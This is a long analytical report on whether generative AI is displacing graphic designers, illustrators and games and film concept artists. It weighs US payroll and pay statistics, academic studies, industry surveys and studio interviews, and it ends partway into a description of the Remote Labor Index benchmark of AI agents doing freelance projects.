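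Geography also limits the comparison. Only 14% of the freelancers in Hui and colleagues' image sample were in the US. When an American company generates a logo instead of buying one on Upwork, the freelancer who loses the work may well be in Dhaka. A designer in New York might have lost that kind of work to offshoring years earlier, so AI could considerably harm platform freelancers before it affects her.

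The results are an even weaker guide to demand for salaried designers. A client can skip one job in five more easily than an employer can cut a fifth of a position, and staff designers do much more than make pictures. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found a wide gap of this kind in other occupations: demand for skills such as writing and translation fell by 20% to 50% on online platforms, while AI's economic effects in Denmark were smaller than 1%. The fall in demand on platforms could later spread to employees, or it could stay mostly on platforms if employers use the time their designers save to produce more.

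## Do employment and pay figures show designers losing jobs?

Employment statistics cover salaried staff, who don't appear in freelance platforms' records. Politano calculated in September 2026 that US creative industries had lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years, about 50,000 of them in the latest year. Only the recessions of 2001 and 2008 brought losses of similar length and severity, and this time the wider economy was not in recession.

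Most of the lost jobs were outside the design industry. Film and sound recording lost about 100,000 and written publishing more than 70,000, which leaves roughly 30,000 for everything else, including broadcasting, streaming and graphic design. Designers probably held few of the jobs lost in film and publishing. In May 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, graphic designers held 0.83% of jobs in film and video and 3.8% of jobs in newspaper, magazine and book publishing. If they lost work at the same rate as their colleagues, about 830 designers in film and 2,660 in publishing would have lost their jobs, or 2% of the 170,000 jobs lost in those industries.

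### Is AI behind the losses?

Politano thinks the clearest sign of AI's influence is that every part of the digital arts is losing jobs while in-person entertainment is still growing. Live entertainment serves as a comparison group, as in an informal difference-in-differences analysis, because AI can generate pictures and songs but can't stage concerts.

The pandemic makes that comparison difficult. In 2020 it closed theatres and concert halls and kept people at home watching streamed series. Even without AI, employment after 2022 could have risen at live venues as they regained lost jobs and fallen at streaming companies as they cut jobs they had added.

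Politano also names rival causes: Hollywood mergers, studios moving production abroad, and audiences leaving traditional media for creators on social media. Newspapers and magazines have been cutting jobs for decades. The recent downturn in graphic design is harder to explain this way, because Politano describes it as unusual after calmer years. But the rival causes could still affect designers. For example, a YouTuber who takes viewers from a television channel may pay someone to design thumbnails, but probably through individual commissions, which would not appear on a payroll.

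*AI Skill Demand and Employment Stratification in Copyright-Intensive Information Industries* (Palmedo, Lutes and Safner, 2026) makes a more formal comparison. Between the last quarters of 2022 and 2024, payroll employment in American film, publishing and broadcasting fell by 6.0% on average, while it rose by 3.9% in other industries. The two groups had followed parallel trends before generative AI arrived. This is better evidence than the contrast with live entertainment because the comparison covers the whole economy, but the economists don't claim that AI caused the gap. Their publishing category also includes software companies, and they left out design firms because the data combine them with law firms and consultancies.

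### Counting designers in every industry

An industry count includes everyone a film studio or publisher employs, from accountants to camera operators, while an occupation count includes everyone who does a particular job, whoever employs them. A count of jobs at specialised design firms would miss most graphic designers. Of the 215,930 graphic designers the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted in May 2019, only 27,720, or 13%, worked for such firms. The rest worked for advertising agencies, printers, publishers, manufacturers and many other employers.

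The Bureau of Labor Statistics' count of the occupation comes from a survey of employers. It dipped to 201,440 in May 2020 and recovered to 214,260 by May 2024, nearly two years after image generators became widely available. The next count, in the bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), was much lower.

| May of | Graphic designers on US payrolls | Median annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 215,930 | $52,110 |
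| 2020 | 201,440 | $53,380 |
| 2023 | 212,720 | $58,910 |
| 2024 | 214,260 | $61,300 |
| 2025 | 197,830 | $62,960 |

The number of staff designers fell by 16,430, or 7.7%, between 2024 and 2025. This is the best evidence in the official statistics that they are losing jobs. The fall is too large to be explained by sampling error, since the margin of error was about 1.4% for the 2023 count and is probably similar for the later ones.

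The Bureau's method is a better reason for caution. It estimates the mix of jobs in each kind of workplace from six rounds of survey replies collected over three years, then applies that mix to each workplace's recent total staff. Consecutive May estimates share four of their six rounds. If every round counted equally and nothing else changed, the two newest rounds would need to show about 23% fewer designers than the two they replaced to lower the total by 7.7%. Agencies and in-house teams are unlikely to have cut that deeply. Some of the fall may instead come from lower total employment in the industries that employ designers, which affects the estimate much sooner than a change in the mix of jobs does.

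Other occupations also changed sharply over the same year. The number of people who arrange shop windows and displays fell by 14%, compared with 7.7% for graphic designers, although image generators can't set up physical displays. The number of commercial and industrial designers, who design manufactured products, rose by 11%, and the number of art directors rose by 5%. The fall in graphic designers is therefore not unusual enough to show by itself that AI was the cause. Their number had also fallen by 6.7% between 2019 and 2020, before commercial image generators existed.

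The number of graphic designers per 1,000 American employees fell from about 1.47 in 2019 to 1.40 in 2023 and 1.27 in 2025. If the share had stayed at its 2023 level, there would have been about 217,700 designers in May 2025, roughly 20,000 more than there actually were. If it had kept falling at the pace of 2019 to 2023, there would have been about 212,300, or roughly 14,000 more. AI may account for much of this shortfall or very little of it.

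Part of the long decline comes from print. Between 2019 and 2023, the number of designers working for printers fell from 19,910 to 16,420, and the number working for publishers fell from 13,720 to 11,100. Together, the two industries lost about 6,100 designers, almost double the net loss across the occupation, because other employers, such as advertising agencies, were adding designers.

Changes in job titles could also explain some of the fall in the number of graphic designers. The Bureau counts web and digital interface designers separately, and in May 2025 there were 113,330 of them, with median pay of $104,000. If an employer gives a graphic designer mostly website work and reports her under that title, the count of graphic designers falls by one even though nobody has lost a job.

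### Who the payroll count leaves out

The survey excludes the self-employed. The Bureau's projections use a wider count, which O\*NET OnLine gives as 265,900 graphic designers in 2024, about 51,600 more than were on payrolls. Self-employed designers probably make up most of the difference, since Firsthand's *Digital Designers*, a careers guide, puts them at about 18% of graphic designers, or roughly 48,000 people. The wider count fell by about 2% in two years, from 270,900 in 2022, according to O\*NET OnLine.

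The gap is far wider for illustrators and animators. The table combines the payroll figures with the broader counts in Adobe's *The Economic State of Creative Professions* (2026), which summarizes official data.

| Occupation | On payrolls, May 2024 | On payrolls, May 2025 | Wider count, 2024 | Median pay, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic designers | 214,260 | 197,830 | 265,900 | $62,960 |
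| Fine artists, including illustrators | 10,000 | 11,220 | 26,500 | $55,490 |
| Special effects artists and animators | 21,280 | 19,970 | 57,100 | $102,030 |

About 81% of graphic designers were on payrolls in 2024, but only 38% of fine artists were. The fine artists' category also combines illustrators with painters and sculptors. Its 12% rise in a year therefore doesn't show that illustrators kept their work. Staff illustrators could have gained jobs, or museums could have hired sculptors, while freelance illustrators lost commissions that payroll figures don't record.

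The count of special effects artists and animators is too erratic to show a trend. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 26,460 in May 2020, and the Bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2021* put it at 20,430 a year later. Plunkett Research's *Employment & Earnings in Selected Entertainment & Media Occupations, U.S.* gives the Bureau's figure for May 2022 as 35,990, a rise of 76% in a year. The 2021 estimate had a margin of error of nearly 20% in either direction, which is too small to account for that rise. The 6% fall between 2024 and 2025 is therefore very weak evidence of a decline in jobs.

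Concept artists have no category of their own, so an employer could reasonably report one as an animator, an illustrator or one of the 6,930 "artists and related workers, all other". If every games studio in the country had dismissed its concept artists in 2024, the job losses would have been spread across several categories, and the figures would not have shown that the jobs belonged to concept artists.

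### Pay has held up better than jobs

Graphic designers' median pay rose by 21% between 2019 and 2025. According to the pay-data site Wagedex, pay in the typical American occupation rose by 24.5% over the same period, and pay for special effects artists and animators rose by 35.6%. Adobe calculates that, after inflation, designers earned 1.2% less in 2025 than in 2015. Their real pay was slightly above its 2015 level until 2020 and then fell.

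Fine artists did much worse, with their pay falling 12.1% after inflation over the decade. Their real pay peaked around 2021 and then fell sharply. The timing fits the arrival of image generators, but consumer prices also rose quickly in those years. Median pay fell 8.4% in the latest year alone, though Adobe advises treating that figure with caution because the sample is small.

Steady pay among designers is only weak evidence that employers still want as many of them. If agencies stop hiring juniors, the lowest salaries disappear from the survey and the median rises without anyone getting a raise. Adobe suggests that something like this happened to film and video editors, whose numbers fell by 11.3% in a year while their median pay rose by 6.3%. Graphic designers' median pay rose by 2.7% as their numbers fell, which could have the same explanation or reflect ordinary raises.

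### Did the most exposed artists do worse?

These counts can't separate AI from everything else that affects artists' jobs. Makridis (2025), in *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, tried to do that by comparing artistic occupations with each other. The study, which appeared in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in 2026, had four steps:

1. Give each artistic occupation an exposure score, using an index published in 2024 that estimates the share of its tasks that a large language model could do or assist with.
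2. Collect earnings and employment figures for 2017 to 2024 from the Bureau's survey of employers and from the American Community Survey, a survey of households that includes freelancers.
3. Compare how the more exposed and less exposed occupations changed after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.
4. Use Gallup's surveys of workers from 2023 to 2025 to find out how artists were using AI.

The scores vary widely by occupation. *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, Makridis's article for Gallup, gives music directors and composers the highest score listed, about 0.70. Special effects artists and animators score 0.54, art directors about 0.50, actors 0.18 and dancers 0.04.

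Earnings in the more exposed occupations did not fall relative to the others. In the employer survey, the estimates were slightly positive but statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the household survey, artists in exposed occupations earned modestly more in 2023, but that gain shrank in 2024.

The employment results were less clear. Weaker job growth in exposed occupations in 2023 appeared in some versions of the analysis but not in others. Palmedo and colleagues cite the study as finding employment reductions among the most exposed artists, but Makridis describes the evidence less firmly, as "more mixed". In a summary for the Association for Cultural Economics International, Makridis points out that employers can change staffing and contracts faster than pay, so early harm would be most likely to appear in jobs.

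Hours changed more clearly than employment or earnings. Artists in exposed occupations worked longer hours from 2022 onwards, and were still doing so in 2024. Makridis suggests that they may be producing more versions and doing more coordination without being paid more for it. If so, their hourly pay has fallen even where annual earnings look stable. For example, an animator who earned $60,000 for 1,800 hours and now earns the same for 1,900 makes about 5% less per hour.

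But the hours began to rise in 2022, and ChatGPT, released on 30 November, can't have had much effect on that year's total. Image generators came out a few months earlier, but the exposure index doesn't measure what they can do. The pandemic is a likelier cause of at least the first part of the increase, because it affected artists who are more exposed to AI very differently from those who are less exposed.

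The pandemic also complicates the employment comparison. The occupations with the lowest scores include dancers and actors, whose work largely stopped in 2020. Their employment could grow quickly as theatres and film sets reopened, making animators and art directors look worse. The counts are also unstable. The number of actors on payrolls rose 42% between May 2024 and May 2025, from 38,800 to 55,000, for reasons that have very little to do with AI exposure.

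The exposure index is the main problem with applying these results to commercial artists. It ranks occupations by what language models can do, but an illustrator's central task is drawing. The index could therefore place illustrators among the less exposed occupations, even though image generators compete with them directly. Any work they lost would then lower the comparison group's results and obscure the harm from AI. Graphic designers may not be in the comparison. The Gallup article does not list a score for them, and in it Makridis treats design as a neighbouring field that might learn from the arts.

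Some of the data also predate 2024. If the Bureau built its May 2024 estimates from the usual six survey rounds, three of them took place before ChatGPT's release. The study also stops before the 7.7% fall in graphic designers. In *Post-ChatGPT* (2026), an article from the W. P. Carey School of Business, where Makridis works, Makridis accepts that the research captures the early days of generative AI and that the technology's effects may change. The study provides good evidence against a sudden collapse in artists' earnings by 2024, but little evidence of how image generators have affected designers and illustrators since.

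### What job advertisements add

Vacancies respond sooner than employment, because an employer can stop advertising jobs long before it dismisses anyone. Adobe reports that advertisements for creative professionals in the US rose by 8%, from about 10,500 in September 2025 to 11,300 in April 2026. The share listing AI skills rose from 10% to 15%. Adobe concludes that AI is redistributing creative work rather than replacing creative workers.

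The two totals come from different sources. For September, Adobe collected about 28,000 advertisements mentioning creative software from the job site Indeed and the portfolio sites Behance and Dribbble. Indeed then changed its policy, so the April figures come from about 25,000 advertisements gathered by Revelio Labs, a workforce-data company. A difference of 800 could easily result from which websites each collection covered or how it removed duplicates. The change in sources could also have affected the figures for AI requirements, though an increase from 10% to 15% is harder to explain that way.

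Even if the comparison were consistent, two dates about six months apart wouldn't be enough to distinguish a trend from seasonal hiring. One vacancy can also produce several advertisements or none, and some advertisements are for replacing designers who resigned, which doesn't add jobs. Adobe acknowledges that advertisements are not hires and that its data don't show a trend over several years. Adobe would also benefit if designers felt confident enough about their prospects to keep subscribing to its software.

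Adobe's interviews include some evidence of displacement. Several creative professionals said they were making fewer social media images because clients had begun generating their own. They said clients had become more willing to accept adequate but unremarkable work, while demand for major advertising had held steady. A designer whose employer loses social media work may keep her job for some time because she has other tasks, but the employer may not need to replace designers who leave.

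### Are beginners losing out?

Junior designers often do the work that AI handles most easily, such as resizing an advertisement for ten websites or making rough versions of a layout. Agencies could therefore cut junior posts first, perhaps by not refilling them. The official figures can't show whether this is happening in graphic design, because the Bureau's occupation count doesn't separate juniors from experienced staff.

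The lowest-paid tenth of designers earned less than $30,810 in 2019 and less than $36,420 in 2023. That threshold rose by 18%, while median pay rose by 13%. The faster rise at the bottom could mean that the lowest-paid jobs disappeared, or that employers had to pay more to attract beginners. AI is unlikely to be the main reason, because most of the period came before image generators.

Palmedo and colleagues studied employment by age in film, publishing and broadcasting, though not in design. They compared the number of job advertisements asking for AI skills in each metropolitan area with the number of people employed there. Areas with more of these advertisements tended to have fewer workers aged 22 to 24, and this link became stronger after late 2022. The same areas tended to have more mid-career workers, though that link weakened over the same period.

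This fits the idea that AI is reducing entry-level work, but the link between AI skills and fewer young workers existed before generative AI. Companies that were restructuring for other reasons may also have wanted more AI specialists and fewer trainees. Employees aged 22 to 24 at a publisher include sales assistants and junior programmers as well as designers.

The most direct claim about junior creative jobs comes from D&AD, a British organisation that runs design and advertising awards. Its *AI & Creativity Report 2026* (2026) states that entry-level jobs "are disappearing" because AI does the repetitive work that juniors used to learn from. According to May's *D&AD has a stark message for creatives* (2026), D&AD's researchers spent 82 hours talking to 197 creative leaders in 30 countries, or about 25 minutes per person, and analysed more than 10,000 award entries.

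Founders and creative directors know whether they have stopped hiring juniors, so their accounts deserve some weight. But D&AD's summary gives no before-and-after count of posts, and the interviewees also included strategists, producers and lecturers, some of whom may not hire anyone. Award-winning agencies may also recruit differently from packaging firms or local councils. Shutterstock Studios, which sells AI-assisted production, sponsored the research but has no obvious reason to exaggerate the loss of junior jobs.

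D&AD describes a plausible way for the damage to spread. May quotes it as saying that AI is replacing "Layouts, first drafts, mockups". Beginners learn by doing these tasks badly and having a senior designer explain what is wrong. An agency that gives the tasks to AI saves a junior's salary now but may have nobody to promote in five years. Experienced designers could then become scarce, which would raise their pay while making the profession harder to enter.

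Agencies' prices may add to the pressure. According to D&AD, seven in ten agencies have kept their charges the same since AI sped up the work, and clients have received the benefit. But clients benefit only when an agency charges by the hour. That agency earns less from a quicker job, so it has less money to train anyone. An agency that charges a fixed price per job keeps the saving and could afford to hire a junior.

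Beginners may also struggle because more people are competing for the same number of junior posts. Adobe estimates that about 12 million American adults are training to move into creative work, 93% of them from other careers. That figure is scaled up from a screening question in an online survey and looks far too high, since all arts, design, entertainment, sports and media occupations together had about 2 million payroll jobs in May 2025. But even a tenth of it would far exceed the roughly 20,000 openings for graphic designers each year in the official projections.

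## What has happened to concept artists in games and film?

Official statistics have no category for concept artists, so the most detailed figures come from surveys of the games industry. The organisers of the Game Developers Conference (GDC), a large annual event, published their latest survey in November 2026. It found that 40% of respondents use generative AI at work (Lane, 2026, *40% of game developers use generative AI according to a new report*) and that 34% had been laid off in the past two years (GamesRadar+, *34% of game devs were laid off in the past 2 years*). Both figures had risen since January, but they cover everyone from programmers to marketing staff, and they don't show that AI caused the layoffs.

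### One character, from brief to model

Suppose a game needs a ferry captain who secretly smuggles refugees. A concept artist would typically design her in seven steps:

1. **Brief.** The art director explains who the captain is and what the design must achieve. Players have to recognise her from across a harbour, for example, and the animators can't handle a long cloak.
2. **References.** The artist collects photographs of ferry crews, oilskin coats and old life jackets.
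3. **Small sketches.** She draws 20 or 30 tiny figures, often only silhouettes, to find a shape that stands out at a distance.
4. **Variations.** The art director picks two or three sketches, and the artist tries different hats, coats, ages and colours.
5. **Chosen design.** She paints the version that the art director prefers in detail.
6. **Views from several angles.** She draws the captain from the front, side and back, so that every strap and pocket is in the same place each time.
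7. **Notes for the modellers.** She adds close-ups and instructions for the people who will build the captain in 3D, such as which buckles open and how stiff the coat is.

Concept artists spend much of their paid time on sketches and variations, most of which players never see. An AI tool can therefore reduce their hours even if the art director rejects every picture it produces.

Most reported uses of AI are in the first four steps. Some clients now send a generated picture with the brief. Larian Studios, which made the role-playing game *Baldur's Gate 3*, has used AI to look for references and rough out compositions. *Beyond Copy-and-Paste* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes a mid-size studio's chief technology officer, who said a concept artist had been reluctant to use AI but "now she cannot work without it". She designs a weapon herself, has the software generate variations and keeps the nine best.

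A few companies have tried to generate the concept art itself. Bain & Company's *How Will Generative AI Change the Video Game Industry* describes Blizzard Diffusion, an image generator that Blizzard, the maker of *World of Warcraft*, trained on its own games to produce concept art. One pilot project in Ahmed's research also adapted a model to a studio's house style. Neither account gives the number of artists who used the tool or the share of its output that the studio kept.

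The last two steps are harder to hand over to AI, because the drawings have to be consistent with each other and show something a modeller can build. In a single picture, viewers may not notice that the captain's lantern isn't attached to anything, but the modeller needs to know what it hangs from. Ahmed reports that 3D art is also still a challenge for AI, since a 3D model has to work inside the game as well as look convincing.

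Speeding up one step may save less time than it seems to. If designing a captain character takes ten working days, and AI cuts the time spent on variations from two days to half a day, the whole job falls to eight and a half days, a saving of 15%. The studio could then book the artist for less time or ask her for more characters.

### The dispute over references

In December 2025 Larian's chief executive, Swen Vincke, faced a backlash over the studio's use of AI in concept work. Techdirt's *Larian Studios The Latest To Face Backlash Over Use of AI* quotes his angry denial that Larian was replacing concept artists. He wrote that the studio had 72 artists, including 23 concept artists, and was hiring more. They used AI, he said, to explore references, "just like we use google and art books", and to make rough compositions that they replaced with original work.

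Larian was therefore using AI in step 2 and at the start of step 3. Vincke regarded this as preparation for concept art, and said he had never described it as developing the art itself. But an artist makes many design decisions while choosing references and trying out shapes. If AI supplies the first composition, she starts by reacting to a picture instead of working out her own.

Vincke's staffing figures show that a studio can use AI at this stage while expanding its art team. They are weaker evidence about the rest of the industry, because Larian had recently had a huge hit and could afford to hire. Larian might have hired even more concept artists if it hadn't used AI, although nothing in his statement suggests that.

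After Vincke's defence, the website This Week in Videogames spoke to a dozen games concept artists with experience at companies ranging from small independent studios to the largest in the industry. Creative Bloq's *AI was supposed to make artists' work easier* reports that all of them said image generators had made their work harder, even when clients or colleagues used the pictures only as references. The art director Paul Scott Canavan said that more and more clients were generating an image close to what they wanted and asking him to make "something like this", a practice he said "absolutely invalidates the entire creative process".

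One likely reason is that a generated picture contains less reliable information than a photograph. A photograph of a real oilskin coat shows how it fastens and where it wears out. A generated coat can look convincing and still have a flap that covers no pocket, so the artist may have to look up real coats too. A client who sees a polished picture can also settle on an idea of the character before the artist has suggested anything.

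All 12 artists shared this view. If 80% of all concept artists held it, 12 chosen at random would all agree only about 7% of the time (0.8¹² ≈ 0.07). The view may be almost universal, but more likely the site mostly reached artists who disliked AI. The artist who "cannot work without it" seems to be an exception, but an executive at her studio described her that way, and she might put it differently.

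The interviews are about working conditions, which can get worse without anyone losing a job. For example, a client who believes an AI-generated picture saves time might offer a freelancer five days' pay to design a character. If she has to correct the picture's mistakes and the job takes seven days, her daily pay falls by 29%.

### What studio managers report

Ahmed, a games industry veteran at the Wharton School's Generative AI Labs, led 20 interviews of 60 to 90 minutes with people at American and European studios. All the studios had adopted at least some AI, so the research can't show how common adoption is. The interviewees included executives, product managers, engineers, game designers and art managers, but Ahmed does not list concept artists among them. This may partly explain why the interviews sound more optimistic than those in This Week in Videogames.

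The studios had most success automating single tasks. They had much more trouble automating whole processes that involved several teams, because so much depended on unwritten knowledge. For instance, an art director may know that the lead animator always rejects wide sleeves. Someone has to discover and record many such rules before AI can follow them, and employees who fear for their jobs have little reason to help.

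Artists were the most worried. The chief financial officer of a mobile games studio described "several crisis meetings" with artists who feared losing their jobs or becoming mere "prompters". Artists resisted a plan to generate concept art in the house style, and the plan needed more support from senior managers. They broadly supported a project to halve the time spent updating standard art assets, because that work was repetitive.

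In some of the clearest cases in Ahmed's research, artists lost work because people outside the art department used AI. One studio's marketing team used it to produce 16 versions of its material and tested which art style appealed to players. Ahmed writes that the tests would once have required several concept artists. An engineer generated 30 icons in a day instead of waiting weeks for a contractor.

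The marketing example probably overstates the loss. Without AI, the team might have paid for four styles instead of 16, or relied on the art director's judgement and paid for none.

Only three of the 20 studios had built AI into the work of their whole team, and all three had done so from the beginning. One had five technical staff. Ahmed also quotes the chief executive of a start-up, who said that two of its leaders were doing work for which "we would've been hiring people" two years earlier. Such a studio may never hire a concept artist, which layoff figures would not show.

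By contrast, a senior technical manager at a AAA (big-budget) game studio had seen no staff cuts because of AI. The manager could imagine a franchise with a thousand employees making 100 maps for each game instead of ten, without anyone losing a job. Demand for updates could support that extra output. Ahmed cites an estimate that 72% of the time people spend on PC, PlayStation and Xbox games goes to titles at least six years old, which need regular new content to keep their players.

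Concept artists may benefit less than other artists from this kind of growth. A new map for an existing game can reuse many of its designs, while a new game needs someone to invent its characters and places. If studios use AI to extend successful games instead of starting new ones, they could employ as many artists overall as before but fewer concept artists.

### How many games workers use AI?

GDC's *2026 State of the Game Industry*, published in January 2026, surveyed more than 2,300 people and found that 36% used generative AI in their jobs. The figure was 30% at game studios and 58% at publishers, support companies and marketing firms, which employ far fewer game artists.

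Most of the users (81%) used AI for research and brainstorming. Fewer used it for daily tasks such as emails (47%), help with code (47%) or prototyping (35%). Only 19% of users, or about 7% of all respondents (0.36 × 0.19), generated assets, the pictures, models, sounds and other components that go into a game. Midjourney was the most popular image or video tool, at 17% of users.

However, the 19% figure for "asset generation" is a poor measure of AI's role in concept art. Concept art usually guides the making of assets but isn't an asset itself, so an artist who generated references for a character would probably tick "research" or "prototyping" instead. The figure could also include people who generated sound effects.

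People in visual and technical arts made up 16% of the sample, or about 370 people, and probably included 3D modellers and animators as well as concept artists. Of this group, 64% thought generative AI was having a negative effect on the industry, compared with 52% of all respondents. Some people who dislike AI still use it. A senior artist in Ukraine wrote, "AI is theft. I have to use it, otherwise I'm gonna get fired."

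Several other surveys, collected in Outlook Respawn's *Survey Indicates Falling Generative AI Use Among Game Developers* (2026), found very different levels of use. In surveys by the Game Developer Collective and the research firm Omdia, use rose from 24% in late 2024 to 36% in 2025, then fell to 29% in early 2026. The association that organises the Tokyo Game Show found that 51% of Japanese games companies used generative AI. A 2025 Harris Poll survey for Google Cloud found that 87% of developers used AI agents, which are programs that can carry out several steps of a task.

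| Survey | Who answered | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDC, January 2026 | Over 2,300 games professionals, 54% of them in the US | Generative AI use in their own job | 36% overall, 30% at studios |
| GDC, November 2026 | Over 2,600 games professionals in 69 countries | Generative AI use in their own job | 40% |
| Game Developer Collective and Omdia, early 2026 | Game developers | Use of generative AI tools | 29%, down from 36% a year earlier |
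| Tokyo Game Show organisers | 54 Japanese games companies | Use anywhere in the company | 51% |
| Harris Poll for Google Cloud, 2025 | 615 developers in the US, South Korea and three Nordic countries | Use of AI agents | 87% |

Much of the disagreement between the surveys arises because they measure different things. The 29% for developers in early 2026 almost matches GDC's 30% for people at studios. The Japanese figure is a share of companies, and a company can count as a user even if very few of its employees use AI. In a company of 50 people who each have a 3% chance of using it, the chance that at least one does is 78% (1 − 0.97⁵⁰). GDC also asked whether people's companies or departments used generative AI, and 52% said yes, almost the same as the Japanese result.

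The Google Cloud figure is harder to explain. Agents are only one kind of AI tool, so fewer people should use them than use generative AI overall. The respondents may have understood "agents" very broadly. The choice of countries could also have raised the result, since Finland and South Korea have many mobile games companies. In GDC's November survey, 70% of people at mobile-only studios used generative AI, according to 林's *遊戲開發者大會報告* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Google also sells AI services to games companies, so it has an interest in showing that they are popular. Even so, only a very unusual sample would turn 30% into 87%, and the 87% figure should not be treated as typical of artists.

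Use may not have fallen in 2025. The Game Developer Collective's drop of seven percentage points could reflect developers giving up on disappointing tools, or a change in who answered. GDC's increase from 36% to 40% could also reflect a change in who answered. It is slightly larger than random error would normally produce in samples of this size, but the November sample was larger and more international. In *GDC survey captures changing game professional views of AI adoption* (Takahashi, 2026), the conference's Beth Elderkin says that people in Asia have different views from those in North America and Europe. GDC had warned in January that reliable comparisons between years would have to wait until 2027.

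Pressure to use AI also depends on the employer. *GDC 調查：四成遊戲開發者已導入生成式 AI* (林, 2026) reports that 27% of developers at AAA studios felt encouraged or pressed to use it, compared with 9% at independent studios. AAA studios also employ the largest art teams, so concept artists may feel this pressure more often than the overall figures suggest.

WN Hub's *Game developers in Europe are more worried that artificial intelligence will push* gives early results for games workers in Europe from the 2026 Big Games Industry Employment Survey. Of those surveyed, 61% feared pressure to work faster or produce more because of AI, and 35% feared that it would threaten their job or reduce demand for their role. AI had already affected the work of 78%, including 33% who described a major change. The 78% may include people who don't use AI themselves, such as an artist who has to correct a client's generated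 picture.

### China and film

Some of the earliest reports of game illustrators losing work to image generators came from China in 2023. The Western surveys are a poor guide to what has happened there since. Only 1% of respondents to GDC's January survey, about 23 people, lived in China, and very few of them can have been concept artists.

Large Chinese companies' use of AI may also have little to do with concept art. Bain & Company's example is the publisher NetEase, which announced that it would use generative AI to let players chat with characters in the mobile version of *Justice Online*. That could affect writers and voice actors more than artists. The growth in cheap personal orders on a Chinese commission platform is also a poor guide to studio employment, because deciding how many concept artists to employ is very different from buying a portrait of your game character.

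Concept artists in film and animation follow similar steps, but their drawings may go to costume makers and set builders as well as 3D modellers. A design that only works from the front is even less usable for a physical costume. But a director pitching an idea to a studio needs only a few striking pictures, without instructions for building anything. An image generator could probably replace that kind of work more easily than the design of a character who appears throughout a film.

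The Animation Guild, the American animation workers' union, helped commission the 2023 CVL Economics survey. In it, managers in film and television were less likely than those in games and streaming to expect AI to affect concept art. This may be because games studios began experimenting with image generators early. The difference could also be due to chance, because the margin of error for games and streaming was about 12 percentage points.

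Those were expectations about tasks from three years ago, and later events have not settled whether the managers were right. Katzenberg's deadline passed with no documented case of the 90% cut he forecast in the work behind an animated film, but a studio could make much smaller savings in concept art without anyone outside noticing. The job losses in American film also have other causes, such as mergers and production moving abroad, and if fewer films start, there is less concept work even if no studio uses AI.

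### Layoffs and the part AI plays in them

Layoffs in games have been severe. In GDC's January survey, 28% of respondents, and 33% of those in the US, had been laid off in the previous two years. By November, 林 reports, the figures were 34% and 39%. More than half of those laid off were still out of work, and 21% of all respondents were unemployed. The real shares could be lower if people who have just lost a job are especially keen to answer an industry survey, or higher if they have stopped following industry news.

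Employers rarely blamed AI. GDC asked people affected by layoffs for up to three reasons that their companies had given:

| Reason the company gave | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Restructuring | 43% |
| Budget cuts | 38% |
| Market conditions | 38% |
| A cancelled project | 32% |
| A change in strategy | 31% |
| Automation or AI | 6% |

About 17% of respondents to GDC's January survey had lost a job in the previous year. If 6% of those people were told AI was a reason, that is about 1% of the sample, or 23 people. If visual and technical artists were as likely as other respondents to be in this group, about four of the 23 would be artists, and perhaps none would be concept artists. The survey is therefore far too small to measure how many concept artists have lost their jobs to AI, even if every employer was honest about its reasons.

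Some employers probably didn't disclose AI's role in their layoffs. A studio that admits to replacing artists with AI risks the kind of anger that Larian faced, while calling the layoffs "restructuring" attracts very little attention. A studio could also cite "budget cuts" when it is spending less on art because AI has made it cheaper. But a company can also have a motive to exaggerate AI's role, since investors may prefer to hear that it is automating than that its last game failed.

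Workers mentioned AI among the causes, along with mismanagement, greed and tariffs. One programmer in India told GDC that investors wanted quick returns to put into generative AI. If that is right, a concept artist can lose her job because of AI even at a studio that never uses it. This would count as displacement, because it would not have happened without AI, even though an image generator would not be doing her work.

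Other surveys also found that money was the main problem. WN Hub's *A total of 44% of professionals in the gaming industry have thought* describes a survey by the recruitment company Skillsearch of 1,000 people, 22% of whom had been laid off within a year. The main reasons included less investment, smaller budgets and too few projects. In InGame Job's *Big Games Industry Employment Survey 2025* (2025), artists, game designers and testers were among the groups that layoffs hit hardest. AI image generators could partly explain the layoffs of artists but are unlikely to explain those of testers.

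None of these surveys separates concept-art jobs lost to AI from other layoffs. Doing that would require studios' own records, such as how many days concept artists worked on comparable games before and after the studio adopted image generators. It would also require the same records from a studio that was equally short of money but did not use AI.

Hiring figures also don't show whether concept artists are getting a smaller share of the openings. *Game job openings increase to 18,000 globally* (Takahashi, 2026) reports that the number of open games jobs worldwide rose for a third year in a row. This suggests that studios are still recruiting, even though many people who lost jobs cannot find new ones.

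The most direct evidence of AI replacing people in games is that 35% of business leaders in the 2026 Big Games survey had decided against hiring someone because AI could do the work. That person could have been a concept artist, a translator or a tester. Some of these leaders might not have hired anyone anyway, since 48% of the founders in the survey were losing money and 60% were deliberately keeping their teams small.

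Layoff figures also leave out lost freelance work, which is especially likely among concept artists. Their freelance contracts are short, so a studio that wants fewer artists can let a contract end. If the studio generates the variations for its next game with AI and books an artist for two weeks instead of four, she loses half her income from that client but isn't counted as laid off.

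## Can AI tools do the whole job?

One explanation for why AI has not replaced more artists is that the tools can make a good picture but can't finish a professional job. A games studio might use them to cut a concept artist's booking from four weeks to two, but it would still need her for those two weeks. A publisher commissioning a cover for the third book in a series needs space for the title, the same heroine as on the first two covers and a file the printer can use, and may want the heroine's coat changed the day before printing. In 2022, image generators failed at most of this. By late 2026, AI could complete many well-specified jobs from start to finish, so the explanation is weaker now.

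### Giving AI real freelance projects

The most direct test of whole jobs is the *Remote Labor Index*, which gives AI agents projects that human professionals have already completed. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected the 240 projects mostly by paying experienced Upwork freelancers for samples of past work. Each project has a brief, the files needed to do the work and the professional's finished version. The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, and include graphic design, 3D modelling, architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Some very large projects raised the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

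The agent receives the brief and the files and must deliver finished work without further help. Three people then compare its work with the professional's, and the majority decides whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. They judge the work as a whole because a design can meet every item on a checklist and still look amateurish. The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but people will nearly always agree when most of the work they judge is a failure.

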